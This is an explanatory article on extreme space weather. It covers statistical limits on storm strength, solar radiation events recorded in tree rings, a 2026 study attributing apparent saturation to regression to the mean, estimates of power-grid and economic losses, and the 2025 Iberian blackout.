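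A ceiling on Dst would not limit many of a storm's other effects. *An extreme coronal mass ejection and consequences for the magnetosphere and Earth* estimates that a "perfect" eruption could drive Dst to about −2,500 nT, and that its shock wave would reach Earth within about 12 hours, compared with about 18 in 1859. The shock would jolt Earth's magnetic field within seconds, and changes that fast drive currents through power lines.

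### A limit from the storm record

The lower limit, −851 nT, comes from statistics alone. *A limit for the values of the Dst geomagnetic index* fits the generalized Pareto distribution to the 38 storms beyond −250 nT between 1957 and 2014, with a shape ξ of −0.13 and a scale σ of 77 nT. Because ξ is negative, the distribution has a hard limit, at a magnitude of 250 + 77/0.13, or roughly 850 nT.

Thirty-eight storms are too few to support such an exact figure. The 95% range for ξ is −0.29 to 0.04, and if ξ is zero or higher, there is no limit. The range for the limit is −183 to −1,519 nT, but the weaker end is impossible because the March 1989 storm reached −589 nT. The curve also fits that storm badly, since it gives a 100-year storm of only −577 nT. If the latest reconstruction of the 1859 storm, −949 ± 30 nT, is right, that storm exceeded the estimated limit.

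### Radiation storms in tree rings

Solar eruptions also throw out very fast protons. A large burst of these protons is called a radiation storm, and it mainly threatens satellites and people in space. The same eruption can cause both a radiation storm and a geomagnetic storm, but one may be more severe than the other.

*Solar extreme events* (Hudson, 2015) reviews evidence that radiation storms become much rarer above a certain size. In early spacecraft data, their peak intensity followed a power law with a tail exponent of only 0.15, which makes a storm ten times as intense only about 30% rarer. That distribution has an infinite mean, so the frequency must fall faster above some size. Protons striking lunar soil and meteorites create radioactive isotopes in amounts that reflect the total dose over very long periods. These records, together with carbon-14 on Earth, imply that the faster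 decline begins at around 10 billion protons per square centimetre.

A downturn makes giant events rarer but does not rule them out. In 2012, Miyake and colleagues found signs of one in the annual rings of two Japanese cedars, where carbon-14 jumped suddenly between the years 774 and 775. High-energy particles create this radioactive form of carbon in the atmosphere. Cosmic rays from outside the solar system produce it at a fairly steady rate, trees absorb it as carbon dioxide, and each ring preserves a sample from its own year. A radiation storm adds a burst, so the rings show a sharp rise followed by a slow decline as the extra carbon disperses.

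According to Cliver and colleagues, the event of 774 made more than three times as much carbon-14 as cosmic rays normally make in a year. Trees from Germany, Russia, California and New Zealand show the same jump in carbon-14. Ice cores from Greenland and Antarctica contain matching spikes of beryllium-10 and chlorine-36, isotopes created by the same particles as carbon-14.

Miyake and colleagues at first doubted that the Sun was responsible, partly because no historical record described a flare of the necessary size. Their energy estimate was also too high because, as Usoskin and others found, they had confused Earth's cross-section with its surface area. Correcting the mistake cut the estimated carbon-14 by a factor of four to five. Some researchers instead proposed a gamma-ray burst elsewhere in the galaxy, but that should have produced little beryllium-10. The discovery of more such events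 also made this explanation unlikely, because nearby bursts should be much rarer. Researchers now call these Miyake events. Besides the one in 774, they have confirmed events in 993, around 660 BC, in 5259 BC and in 7176 BC, and three more candidates await confirmation.

Space-age instruments have recorded nothing comparable. The strongest radiation storm that ground-based detectors have measured at high energies, in February 1956, made about a seventieth as much carbon-14 as the event of 774. Five events in about 9,200 years is about one every 1,800 years, or one every 1,150 if the three candidates are real. At those rates, the lack of a comparable storm in the 70 years of the space age is unsurprising, since the chance of one was only about 4% to 6%.

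A single isotope record can reliably show a radiation storm only if it was at least about 15 times as large as the 1956 storm, so a storm ten times as large could have struck in 1500 without leaving a readable trace. Instruments have not run long enough to show how often storms of that size occur.

Miyake events are of little use for estimating the limit for geomagnetic storms, since researchers have found no clear sign of even the 1859 eruption in ice cores. They are more informative about flares. Hudson roughly estimated that the magnetic field around a large sunspot could release at most 1.3 × 10^33 erg, a figure he considers generous. Cliver and others put the flare of 774 at about 2 × 10^33 erg, roughly four times the energy of the Carrington flare. If both figures are right, the Sun has already exceeded Hudson's maximum. Observations by the Kepler space telescope suggest that a Sun-like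 star produces a flare above 10^34 erg about once in 800 years, though Hudson doubts that the stars observed are similar enough to the Sun.

### Why Earth's response seemed to level off

Earth's response to the Sun may have a limit, even if the Sun itself has no useful one. Most measurements of the solar wind come from spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres closer to the Sun than Earth is. Researchers use the wind's speed and the strength and direction of its magnetic field to calculate an electric field, in millivolts per metre (mV/m), that measures how strongly the wind drives currents around Earth. They compare it with the polar cap index, which measures Earth's response in the same unit using magnetic instruments near the two poles.

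The index rises in proportion to the solar wind's electric field below 3 mV/m, where 95% of the readings lie. Above that, it rises more slowly and appears to flatten, which researchers call saturation. They have proposed ten theories to explain it. Estimates of where saturation begins range from 0.5 to 10 mV/m, and one study found no saturation.

In *Regression to the Mean can Explain Saturation of Geomagnetic Storms* (*Nature*, 2026), Sivadas, Sibeck and colleagues argue that the flattening of Earth's response to strong solar wind is an illusion. They attribute it to regression to the mean, the tendency of the true value behind an extreme reading to be closer to average than the reading is. Because very strong winds are rarer than moderate ones, a very high reading is more likely to come from a weaker wind that the spacecraft overestimated than from a stronger one that it underestimated.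 Earth responds to the wind that actually arrives, so its response looks too small for the reading.

Collecting more data does not remove this effect. Averaging many responses at each point on the curve cancels out random errors in the response, but not random errors in the wind measurements, which put readings in the wrong place along the horizontal axis.

A simple case shows the size of the distortion. Suppose that true wind strength follows a lognormal distribution and that the error multiplies it by a random lognormal factor. Let λ be the share of the variance in measured log strength that is real. Then, on average,

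true strength ∝ (measured strength)^λ

If three quarters of the variance in the solar wind's measured strength is real, a tenfold rise in measured strength corresponds to a true rise of 10^0.75, or about 5.6-fold. A response exactly proportional to the true strength would also rise about 5.6-fold, so its graph against measured strength would bend.

| Rise in measured strength | Average true rise, 90% of variance real | 75% real | 50% real |
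|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 times | 4.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 times | 7.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 20 times | 14.8 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

Researchers need an independent estimate of the measurement error to tell what caused the bend in the graph. A perfectly measured wind would produce the same curve if the response really grew as its 0.75 power.

### What the 2026 study did

Sivadas and colleagues compared one-minute readings from NASA's Wind spacecraft, taken from 1995 to 2019, with the polar cap index. To estimate the error, they used the THEMIS, MMS, Cluster and Double Star spacecraft, which are much nearer Earth and sometimes pass through the magnetosheath, the layer of slowed solar wind just outside Earth's magnetic field. Readings there differed randomly from simultaneous readings upstream by at least 30% of the true value, and the absolute size of the difference grew with the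 strength of the solar wind.

They also allowed for errors in timing. The solar wind's arrival time is uncertain by several minutes, and its effect takes about 17 minutes on average to reach the polar cap, though this delay varies widely. A simulation that combined these errors with a proportional response produced almost the same flattening as the real data.

The team then replaced each upstream reading with the average true value that the simulation gave for it. After this correction, the polar cap index rose in a straight line up to 15 mV/m, as did a separate measure, the strength of the westward electric current in the auroral zone. Extending the line to about 25 mV/m gives roughly twice the response that the flattened curve implies.

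That doubling is an extrapolation. Sivadas and colleagues say they have too little data beyond 15 mV/m to determine the shape of the relationship there, and that saturation in stronger winds remains possible. Above 12 mV/m they had fewer than ten magnetosheath readings in each strength band, so they took their error estimate from spacecraft just outside the magnetosheath. However, the result does not depend on very precise error estimates. Changing the assumed magnitude error by 30% changed the bias by only about 12%, and a 30% change in the timing error changed it by about 10%.

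One weakness of the simulation is that it takes its distribution of true wind strengths from the polar cap index itself. This is reasonable if the response is proportional to the wind, but whether it is proportional is the question being tested. Sivadas and colleagues defend the choice by showing that the simulation also reproduces the distribution of the upstream readings and how their errors vary with strength.

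The paper uses more than a million measurements nearer Earth to estimate the size of the error in the upstream data. Correcting the upstream data for that error gives a straight-line relationship between the solar wind and the currents. NASA's announcement makes the evidence sound more direct, stating that the measurements nearer Earth showed a direct relationship between the two.

### Doubts about the result

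*Nature*'s referees disagreed about how much the study had proved. The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that one referee found it convincing from the start, while another at first advised against publication. The second referee objected that the model counted as measurement error some of the physical changes in the solar wind as it crosses the shock in front of Earth. The referee also rejected the argument that a linear response in ordinary conditions makes a linear response in extreme ones more likely, because some transistors respond in proportion to voltage until they reach a real limit. After two revisions, the referee accepted that the effect could produce about as much flattening as researchers observe, but not that it explains all of the observed flattening.

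Sarah Vines of the Southwest Research Institute, who commented on the study in Physics Today's *Geomagnetic storms could get worse than we thought* (2026), also thinks the older theories may still contain relevant physics.

*Interplanetary electric fields for extreme magnetic storms* (Love, Rigler and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a week before the *Nature* paper, reached the opposite conclusion for Dst. Using hourly wind data from six solar cycles, it found that storm strength rises less than in proportion to the solar wind's electric field, and that linear models are "confidently rejected". The two results may not conflict, since Dst mostly tracks the ring current, while the *Nature* study measured currents at high latitudes. But errors in the wind data would also flatten Love and colleagues' curve, so the flattening alone does not show that Earth's response saturates. Sivadas and colleagues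 also warn that averaging over longer periods adds uncertainty.

Love and colleagues estimate that the 2012 eruption, with a field of 69.6 mV/m, would have caused a storm of about −495 nT (range −378 to −648), less than half the strength in the earlier model. They also associate storms like that of 1989, at −594 nT, with a field of 54 mV/m. The weaker field probably goes with the stronger storm because the first estimate starts from a given field and the second from a given storm, and regression to the mean pulls the expected value towards the average in both cases. For a storm of the 1859 class, they put the field at 95 mV/m (range 68 to 133), substantially less than several earlier studies estimated. They conclude that winds strong enough to cause such storms may be more frequent than researchers had thought.

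The *Nature* result leaves some earlier figures unchanged. Ground instruments measure Dst, so errors in upstream wind data do not affect storm frequencies calculated from the Dst record. Vasyliūnas's limit of −2,500 nT does not depend on saturation, but the longer estimates of the time such a storm could take to build up do. Without saturation, the estimate for a fast, dense wind falls to a little over two hours.

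The result matters most for planning scenarios. Doğacan Öztürk, a co-author, says in the University of Alaska Fairbanks Geophysical Institute's *Extreme solar storms can hit Earth harder than thought* that industries and agencies use worst-case storms to set safety thresholds. A forecaster who has only an upstream reading should still use the flattened curve, because it gives the average response to that reading, errors included, but a planner who starts from the wind that actually strikes Earth should not. If Sivadas and colleagues are right, and if their line continues to 25 mV/m, applying the flattened curve to a true wind of that strength would show only about half the disturbance at high latitudes.

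## What an extreme solar storm would do to a power grid and an economy

During a geomagnetic storm, electric currents high above Earth strengthen and weaken, which changes the magnetic field at the surface. The changing field creates an electric field in the ground, which drives geomagnetically induced current (GIC) along power lines. Whether anyone loses power depends on how transformers and the rest of the grid respond.

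### From magnetic field to blackout

The strength of the electric field depends on geology as well as on how fast the magnetic field changes. In rock that conducts well, the storm sets up underground currents that partly cancel the magnetic change, so the electric field is weaker than in rock that conducts badly. Among survey sites in the northeastern United States, the ones with the strongest and weakest 100-year electric fields are both in Virginia, according to *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026).

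The field acts along a power line's whole length, so a field of 2 volts per kilometre produces 300 volts over a 150-kilometre line. That is tiny beside the line's normal voltage, but big lines have very little resistance. If the full circuit, including the transformers at each end and the ground, has a resistance of 3 ohms, 100 amperes will flow, or about 33 in each of the line's three phases.

Geomagnetically induced current (GIC) enters and leaves the grid through the earth connections of large transformers, which raise and lower the voltage. The grid's own current completes 50 or 60 cycles a second, while GIC takes from about ten seconds to a quarter of an hour to complete one, so inside a transformer GIC acts like a steady current in one direction. It adds to the magnetism of the iron core during one half of each grid cycle, and with enough GIC the core reaches the limit of the magnetism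 it can hold. Engineers call this half-cycle saturation.

The *2012 Special Reliability Assessment Interim Report* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes two dangers, one of which is overheating. When a transformer's core saturates, its magnetic field spills into the windings and metal supports and heats them, which can damage them if the geomagnetically induced current (GIC) is strong and lasts long enough.

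The other danger is a shortage of reactive power, the power that flows back and forth to maintain the magnetic fields in electrical equipment. Without enough of it, the voltage falls. A saturated transformer draws far more reactive power and also distorts the grid's current, which can make protective relays disconnect the devices that supply reactive power. Demand for reactive power then rises while the supply falls, and voltage can collapse across a whole region.

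### Québec, March 1989

On 12 March 1989, Hydro-Québec, the utility that runs Quebec's grid, saw the first voltage fluctuations on its lines. Early the next morning, a second cloud of plasma from the Sun caused rapid changes in the Earth's magnetic field, and distorted current tripped several of the devices that supplied reactive power.

Five lines from the James Bay hydroelectric dams then disconnected. They had been carrying 9,450 megawatts when total demand was about 21,350, according to a company statement reproduced by Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. Losing 44% of its supply made the grid collapse within seconds. The whole sequence took about 90 seconds and left more than six million people without power for about nine hours.

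The company blamed the grid's long lines and its reliance on those reactive-power devices. Simulations cited by the Hydro-Québec engineers Gérin-Lajoie and Guillon point to another possible cause. When the grid's voltage falls, automatic switches called tap changers keep customers' voltage up, which keeps demand high. That demand, together with the extra reactive load, could have brought the grid's voltage down.

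Most of the equipment survived, so the company could restart the grid the same day. But GIC from the same storm later overheated a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey so badly that its owner had to remove it from service.

Published figures for the cost of the Québec blackout conflict. A 2002 paper by Léonard Bolduc put the damage to equipment at $6.5 million and the total cost to the power system at $13.2 million. *Solar storm Risk to the north American electric grid* (2013), from the London insurance market Lloyd's, gives C$13.2 billion. The wider economy lost more than the utility did, but the matching digits suggest that somebody mistakenly changed millions to billions. C$13.2 billion would have been roughly a month of Québec's entire output, which seems too high for nine hours without power.

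### A model of the whole chain

The most complete attempt to calculate each step is by Edward Oughton of George Mason University and colleagues, published in *AGU Advances* in September 2026. *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling* (Oughton, Bor and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version, sets out the method in full.

One study estimated the magnetic field across the United States minute by minute during 92 storms from 1985 to 2024, then converted it to an electric field using measurements of how the ground responds at about 1,700 survey sites. For each site, it fitted a lognormal curve to the peak field in each storm and extended the curve to return periods of up to 250 years. The highest estimated electric field anywhere in the country is about 25 volts per kilometre for a 100-year storm and 32 for a 250-year storm, compared with about 12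 in the storm of May 2024. The 250-year estimate extrapolates from 39 years of data, so it could change greatly with the choice of curve, as the estimates of storm frequency did.

Oughton and colleagues then mapped the grid by matching public data on substations and power lines. The resulting network had 10,464 substations and 16,256 lines, covering everything at 161 kilovolts and above. Utilities do not publish which types of transformer they use or how well the transformers are earthed, so the team drew these details at random 2,000 times and calculated the geomagnetically induced current (GIC) at every substation each time.

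They then needed the chance that a given current knocks out a transformer. For this they used a fragility curve,

P(failure) = Φ[(ln I − ln θ)/β]

where I is the GIC in each phase, θ is the current at which failure is an even bet, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β sets how gradually the risk rises. They set θ at 75 amperes and lowered it by up to 40% for old transformers. They drew β at random between 0.25 and 0.5. With β at 0.375, the middle of that range, the curve gives these chances:

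| GIC per phase | New transformer (θ = 75 A) | Most heavily aged (θ = 45 A) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 A | 1% | 14% |
| 50 A | 14% | 61% |
| 75 A | 50% | 91% |
| 100 A | 78% | 98% |

Age therefore matters as much as the current. But the team had no register of transformer ages, so they inferred them from figures for the smaller transformers that supply local streets, more than half of which are over 33 years old.

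In each run, substations fail at random according to these probabilities. In the model, everyone gets power from the nearest substation and loses it if that substation fails.

The last step is an input-output model, which uses a table of how much each industry buys from every other. If people without power cut their spending by Δf, total output falls by

Δx = (I − A)^(−1) Δf

Here I is the identity matrix, and each entry of A is the amount one industry must buy from another to produce a dollar of output. The inverse adds up the whole chain of lost orders. For example, a closed restaurant buys no food, its supplier books no deliveries, and the haulier buys no fuel. The method counts every missed purchase as lost for good, although customers make some of those purchases later.

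In the published results summarised in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine, a 100-year storm cuts power to 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses and costs $1.22 billion a day. A 250-year storm affects up to 5 million people and costs $1.81 billion a day, about $980 million of it in direct costs. The preprint's cost estimates are higher, at $1.45 billion and $2.04 billion a day.

The 95% range for the published 250-year figure is narrow, from $1.65 billion to $1.96 billion. It covers uncertainty in the model's inputs but not in the storm scenario or the choice of which kinds of failure to model.

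### Testing the model against May 2024

The team compared its modelled currents with the GIC that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large public utility, measured at some of its substations during the storm of May 2024. The correlation between modelled and measured currents ranged from 0.02 at the worst site to 0.70 at the best. Prediction efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, ranged from −15.86 to 0.48. At the worst site, the model's squared errors were almost 17 times those of guessing the average.

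The match was best for changes lasting longer than about four minutes, which cause most of the heating. This supports using the model to estimate average heating across many substations, but not to predict which ones would fail. The comparison also tested only the currents, not the fragility curve used to estimate failures from them.

The Virginia study is an indirect test of that step. Verma and colleagues applied the same approach to the state, using a network of 2,624 substations in the surrounding region. They estimated losses of $145.5 million a day for a 100-year storm and $230.6 million for a 250-year storm, with 339,000 to 535,000 people at risk of losing power. The risk is highest around Richmond, where strong electric fields coincide with many high-voltage lines. With magnetic data for May 2024, they estimated losses of $137.8 million a day and 323,000 people at risk.

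No blackout like that happened in Virginia. The estimate is nearly as large as the one for a 100-year storm, yet Elvidge and Themens rate the May 2024 storm as only a 1-in-12.5-year event by size. Operators had warning and may have prevented some problems. New Zealand's grid company disconnected selected lines during the storm, and measurements and modelling indicate that this reduced geomagnetically induced currents.

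The most likely reason for the gap is that the fragility curve is too pessimistic. It gives a transformer a 50% chance of failing at 75 amperes. The 75-ampere figure comes from a NERC standard, where it marks the point at which engineers must check whether a transformer would overheat. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a measured threshold for failure.

The Virginia total is also about 13% of the published national total, although the state has less than 3% of the US population. Verma and colleagues warn that the two studies use different networks and economic methods. Even so, such a large share is hard to reconcile with the national map, where the worst areas are the upper Midwest and the northeastern coast.

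### What the model leaves out

Oughton and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because they count only failures from overheated transformers. The estimates leave out voltage collapse, failures that cascade from one part of the grid to another, and the time and cost of restoring power.

This is a large omission, since voltage collapse caused the 1989 Québec blackout. Other choices push the estimate up. The 100-year and 250-year maps assume that every site reaches its own peak field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm. The model also ignores backup generators and any action operators take to reduce GIC. If the fragility curve is too pessimistic as well, the estimate is not a lower bound for the damage from overheating. It may still be far below the total cost, because the omitted failures could affect many more people.

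Reporting losses per day also leaves out the most important unknown, how many days the outage lasts. The estimated daily loss grows slowly with storm severity, and a storm 2.5 times rarer costs only about 1.5 times as much per day. The extreme losses in other studies come mostly from larger and much longer blackouts.

### Why estimates run from billions to trillions

Published losses differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even among studies of similar storms.

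| Estimate | Area and outage | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Oughton and colleagues, published version | US, 250-year storm, up to 5 million people | $1.81 billion a day |
| Oughton and others (2017) | US, blackouts assumed to cover 8% to 66% of the population | $6.2 to $41.5 billion a day |
| Lloyd's (2013) | US, storm like that of 1859, 20 to 40 million people, 16 days to 2 years | $0.6 to $2.6 trillion |
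| Schulte in den Bäumen and others (2014) | World, storm like that of 1989, one year | $2.4 to $3.4 trillion |

At $1.81 billion a day, a blackout would have to last about 330 days to reach the bottom of Lloyd's range, and almost four years to reach the top.

The studies agree much better on the cost of one person losing power for one day. The published 2026 figure works out at about $355. The 2017 study, which assumed its blackout areas instead of calculating them, gives roughly $190 to $240. Lloyd's total depends on the length of the outage, and Schulte in den Bäumen, Moran and colleagues describe it in *How severe space weather can disrupt global supply chains* (2014) as the cost of a five-month blackout. On that basis it comes to about $200 to $430. Multiplying $355 by the number of people and the number of days then gives most of the published range:

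| People without power | 9 hours | 16 days | 5 months | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 million | $0.7 billion | $29 billion | $270 billion | $660 billion |
| 20 million | $2.7 billion | $114 billion | $1.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 40 million | $5.3 billion | $227 billion | $2.1 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The loss varies by a factor of eight with the number of people affected and by a factor of almost a thousand with the length of the outage. The table assumes that every day costs the same. In a long outage, firms may move work elsewhere, which would lower the daily cost. Lloyd's points out that the daily cost could also rise once backup generators run out of fuel and water pumps stop.

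One estimate is far outside this pattern. Ishii and others put the loss from a 24-hour blackout of the Kanto region around Tokyo at ¥19.8 to ¥23.8 billion, or about $130 to $160 million. That is less than $4 for each of the region's roughly 43 million people, and the researchers thought even this might be too high. The other studies may therefore agree partly because they use similar methods.

The trillion-dollar estimates also support one another less than they seem to. Lloyd's multiplied the electricity customers would not receive by typical interruption costs, assuming that costs grow in proportion to time. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues used a more sophisticated method, tracing losses through trade among 187 countries, but they assumed rather than calculated that areas at the centre of the storm would lose 10% of their supply for a year. They chose 10% because it gave damage similar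 to earlier estimates, including Lloyd's and the figure of about $13 billion for 1989.

If the 1989 figure is off by a factor of a thousand, the 10% setting is partly fitted to an error. With that 10%, the model gives direct losses from a repeat of the 1989 storm of $165 million a day in Canada and $2.65 billion a day in the United States, although the real storm caused no large blackout in the United States.

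About half of their total falls on countries outside the storm's path. Estimates of these indirect losses vary widely. Eastwood and others, modelling a storm over western Europe in 2018, estimated direct losses of about €9.3 billion and worldwide losses of €787 billion to €1,108 billion, about a hundred times the direct losses. Cambridge Judge Business School (2020), in a scenario based on power cuts in the United States, put the disruption to global supply chains at $0.5 to $2.7 trillion.

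A 2025 survey by the US National Academies repeats a 2008 estimate that a storm like that of 1859 would cost $1 to $2 trillion in the first year alone. A newer Lloyd's scenario, which Delaney summarises in *Lloyd's space weather scenario sees $2.4 trillion economic impact* (2025), gives a worldwide loss of $2.4 trillion over five years, with a range of $1.2 to $9.1 trillion. This wider range reflects the uncertainty better than the 2013 one, but the new scenario also covers satellites, navigation and communications, so the two are not directly comparable.

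### Would the transformers burn out?

How long a blackout lasts depends mainly on which of the two dangers NERC identified comes first. If the voltage collapses and the equipment survives, operators can restart the grid within hours or days. If many large transformers burn out, utilities need replacements. The US Department of Energy reported in 2014 that these took 5 to 16 months to obtain, and longer when demand was high.

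NERC's task force concluded that a severe storm would most likely cause voltage collapse, and that its work did not support predictions of mass transformer failure. It expected damage mainly to transformers that were of certain older designs or near the end of their lives. It also argued that losing a few of the largest transformers would rarely threaten the wider grid.

Lloyd's reached its figure of 20 to 40 million people by simulating a storm like that of 1859 and counting the transformers whose hottest point passed a critical temperature. It did not model voltage collapse. Lloyd's answers the argument about a few transformers by arguing that their location matters more than their number. A storm weaker than that of 1859 might damage only 10 to 20 transformers, but if they all served the same stretch of the Atlantic coast, the outage could still be long.

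Past storms offer some support to both sides. In 1989 a storm knocked out the Québec grid, which returned the same day, but also ruined the transformer in New Jersey. In October 2003 about 50,000 customers in Sweden lost power for less than an hour, but twelve transformers in South Africa, at a latitude engineers had thought safe, were damaged and had to be taken out of service. None of these storms destroyed enough transformers in one place to cause a long blackout.

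That record includes no storm stronger than the one in 1989, so it cannot show what a storm like the one in 1859 would do. An early grid collapse may also protect transformers, because they overheat in this way only when supplied with the grid's alternating current. If operators keep the grid running through the storm, its transformers are exposed for longer.

In one study, PNNL, a US government laboratory, judged that the western North American grid was not at substantial risk because it has few long lines without the capacitors that block geomagnetically induced currents. According to Power Magazine, research by the Electric Power Research Institute suggests that crews could install temporary transformers within days and run them until permanent ones arrive. If that worked for dozens of transformers at once, the longest outages in Lloyd's range would be much less likely.

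The way grids have performed so far gives more support to NERC's view, and a short blackout is the better single prediction. But that prediction is a poor basis for a budget, because most of the expected loss can come from an unlikely long blackout. Suppose that 20 million people lose power, with a 95% chance that it returns in two days and a 5% chance that it takes five months. At $355 per person per day, the short blackout costs $14 billion and the long one about $1.1 trillion. The expected loss is $67 billion, and the long blackout accounts for 80% of it. Halving the probability of the long blackout would cut the expected loss by about 40%, while halving the length of the short one would cut it by only 10%.

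## The Iberian blackout of 2025 and how often large blackouts happen

Grids can also collapse without a solar storm. At 12:33 on Monday 28 April 2025, in mild and mostly sunny weather, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. Published counts of people affected range from 50 to 60 million. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), a summary from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

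The 2025 Iberian blackout had a new kind of cause. Spain's grid had too much reactive power, and its voltage rose until power plants disconnected to protect themselves, whereas in Québec in 1989 the grid ran short of reactive power and its voltage fell. A panel of 49 experts investigated the Iberian blackout for ENTSO-E and published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026.

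### Why the voltage rose

A power line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on its voltage, which changes little, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. Halving the current therefore cuts absorption to a quarter, so a lightly loaded line can produce more reactive power than it absorbs and push up the voltage around it (Bialek, 2026, *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*). Reactive power does not travel well over long distances, so something nearby has to absorb the surplus.

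Conventional power stations usually control voltage, because their generators can adjust how much reactive power they absorb from moment to moment. Just before the blackout, wind and solar plants supplied about 70% of Spain's generation, mostly from the south-west. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had only ten conventional stations controlling voltage, and few of them were in that region. One unit in Andalusia had dropped out the evening before. According to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight but decided in the morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

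Wind and solar plants can also control voltage, as they do in Portugal. Spanish rules instead had them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less when they generated less.

Half an hour before the collapse, the grid began to oscillate. From 12:03, voltage and power flows in Iberia swung every 1.6 seconds for about five minutes because the electronic controls of one plant malfunctioned. From 12:19, generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe every five seconds or so, a pattern that operators know well. Following their procedures, the operators reconnected ten lines, cut exports to France and switched off some reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. These measures stopped the oscillations, but each one also raised the voltage.

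### Ninety seconds

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller ones by 208 MW. Net demand on local networks rises by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels switch off. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
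| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects, and the blackout is total. |

Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that the first cut in output removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165. Each loss raised the voltage, which made more plants disconnect, and their disconnection also left the lines more lightly loaded. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which each failure makes the next more likely.

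The voltage on the main grid near Granada was 417.9 kilovolts when the transformer disconnected, well below Spain's limit of 435. But protective relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or on its local network, where it can be proportionally higher. The panel also found that many owners had set their relays to trip at voltages the rules required their plants to withstand. The Olive Press (2026) reports that the panel could not explain some of the early losses because plant owners said they lacked the data.

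Automatic systems designed for a shortage of generation then cut off customers to balance supply and demand. This made the overvoltage worse, because those customers had also been absorbing reactive power. The investigation concluded, however, that blocking the cuts would not have prevented the blackout.

Crews restored Portugal's grid by 00:22 and Spain's transmission grid by about 04:00. They brought in power from France and Morocco and tried to restart parts of the grid from power stations that can start without outside supply. Several of those attempts failed, and Power Magazine reports that telephone failures at local network companies and power plants slowed the work. Replacing burnt-out transformers would have taken much longer.

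### Who could have stopped it

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) names no single root cause. Its slides show that only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have enough time. Several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and Spanish rules did not penalize this.

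Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) blames the power plants, some for disconnecting when they should not have and others for failing to control voltage. Red Eléctrica, the grid operator, is an interested party, and in April 2026 Spain's competition and markets regulator opened investigations into both it and the large power companies.

Some commentators blamed renewable energy or a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. Bialek, ENTSO-E's panel and Red Eléctrica all reject the inertia explanation. Simulations by Albustami and Taha suggest that the rules for renewable plants mattered more than the number of plants. In their model, based on the British grid, a sudden drop in one plant's output made 17 other plants disconnect. When the plants adjusted their reactive power to the voltage instead of keeping it in fixed proportion to their output, only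 one disconnected.

### Why the one-failure rule did not help

Grid operators plan by a rule called N-1, which requires a grid with N components to keep working after losing any one of them. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the system met the rule on the morning of the blackout, according to every operator's calculations. Red Eléctrica says the events went far beyond what the rule covers.

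A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures, which are practical to check, but about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three, which are not. Ignoring the combinations is reasonable if failures are independent, since two components that are each out of service one hour in a thousand will both be out only one hour in a million. In Spain, rising voltage hit many plants at once and each disconnection raised it further, so the chance of a second failure after the first was much higher than one in a thousand.

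The usual check also misses voltage problems inside the plants. It calculates where flows and voltages on the main grid will settle after a loss, but Albustami and Taha point out that it ignores the plants' relay thresholds. A plant can therefore disconnect while every number on the operator's screen is within limits.

### What records of blackout sizes show

Spain's own history gave little information about the odds of a total blackout. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, notes that the mainland grid had never had one before, and that its worst earlier incidents came in 1977, 1987 and 1994. By the rule of three, 48 years without a total blackout since 1977 are still consistent with a yearly chance of up to about 6%.

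Researchers therefore study blackouts of every size to estimate how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. Benjamin Carreras, David Newman and Ian Dobson did much of the early work, using North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) collects that result and later ones. Its exponents are for the probability density and are one higher than tail exponents, so they are reduced by one in the table. Two rows come from other studies, *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* and *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (2020).

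| Record | Measure of size | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 1984–1998 | Energy not supplied | 0.3 to 1.0 |
| New Zealand | Energy not supplied | 0.6 |
| China | Energy not supplied | 0.8 |
| Europe, seven years | Energy not supplied | 0.7 |
| Europe, seven years | Power lost | 1.1 |
| Norway | Power lost | 0.7 |
| North America, 1984–2002 | Power lost | 1.0 |
| United States, 2002–2018 | Customers affected | 1.3 |

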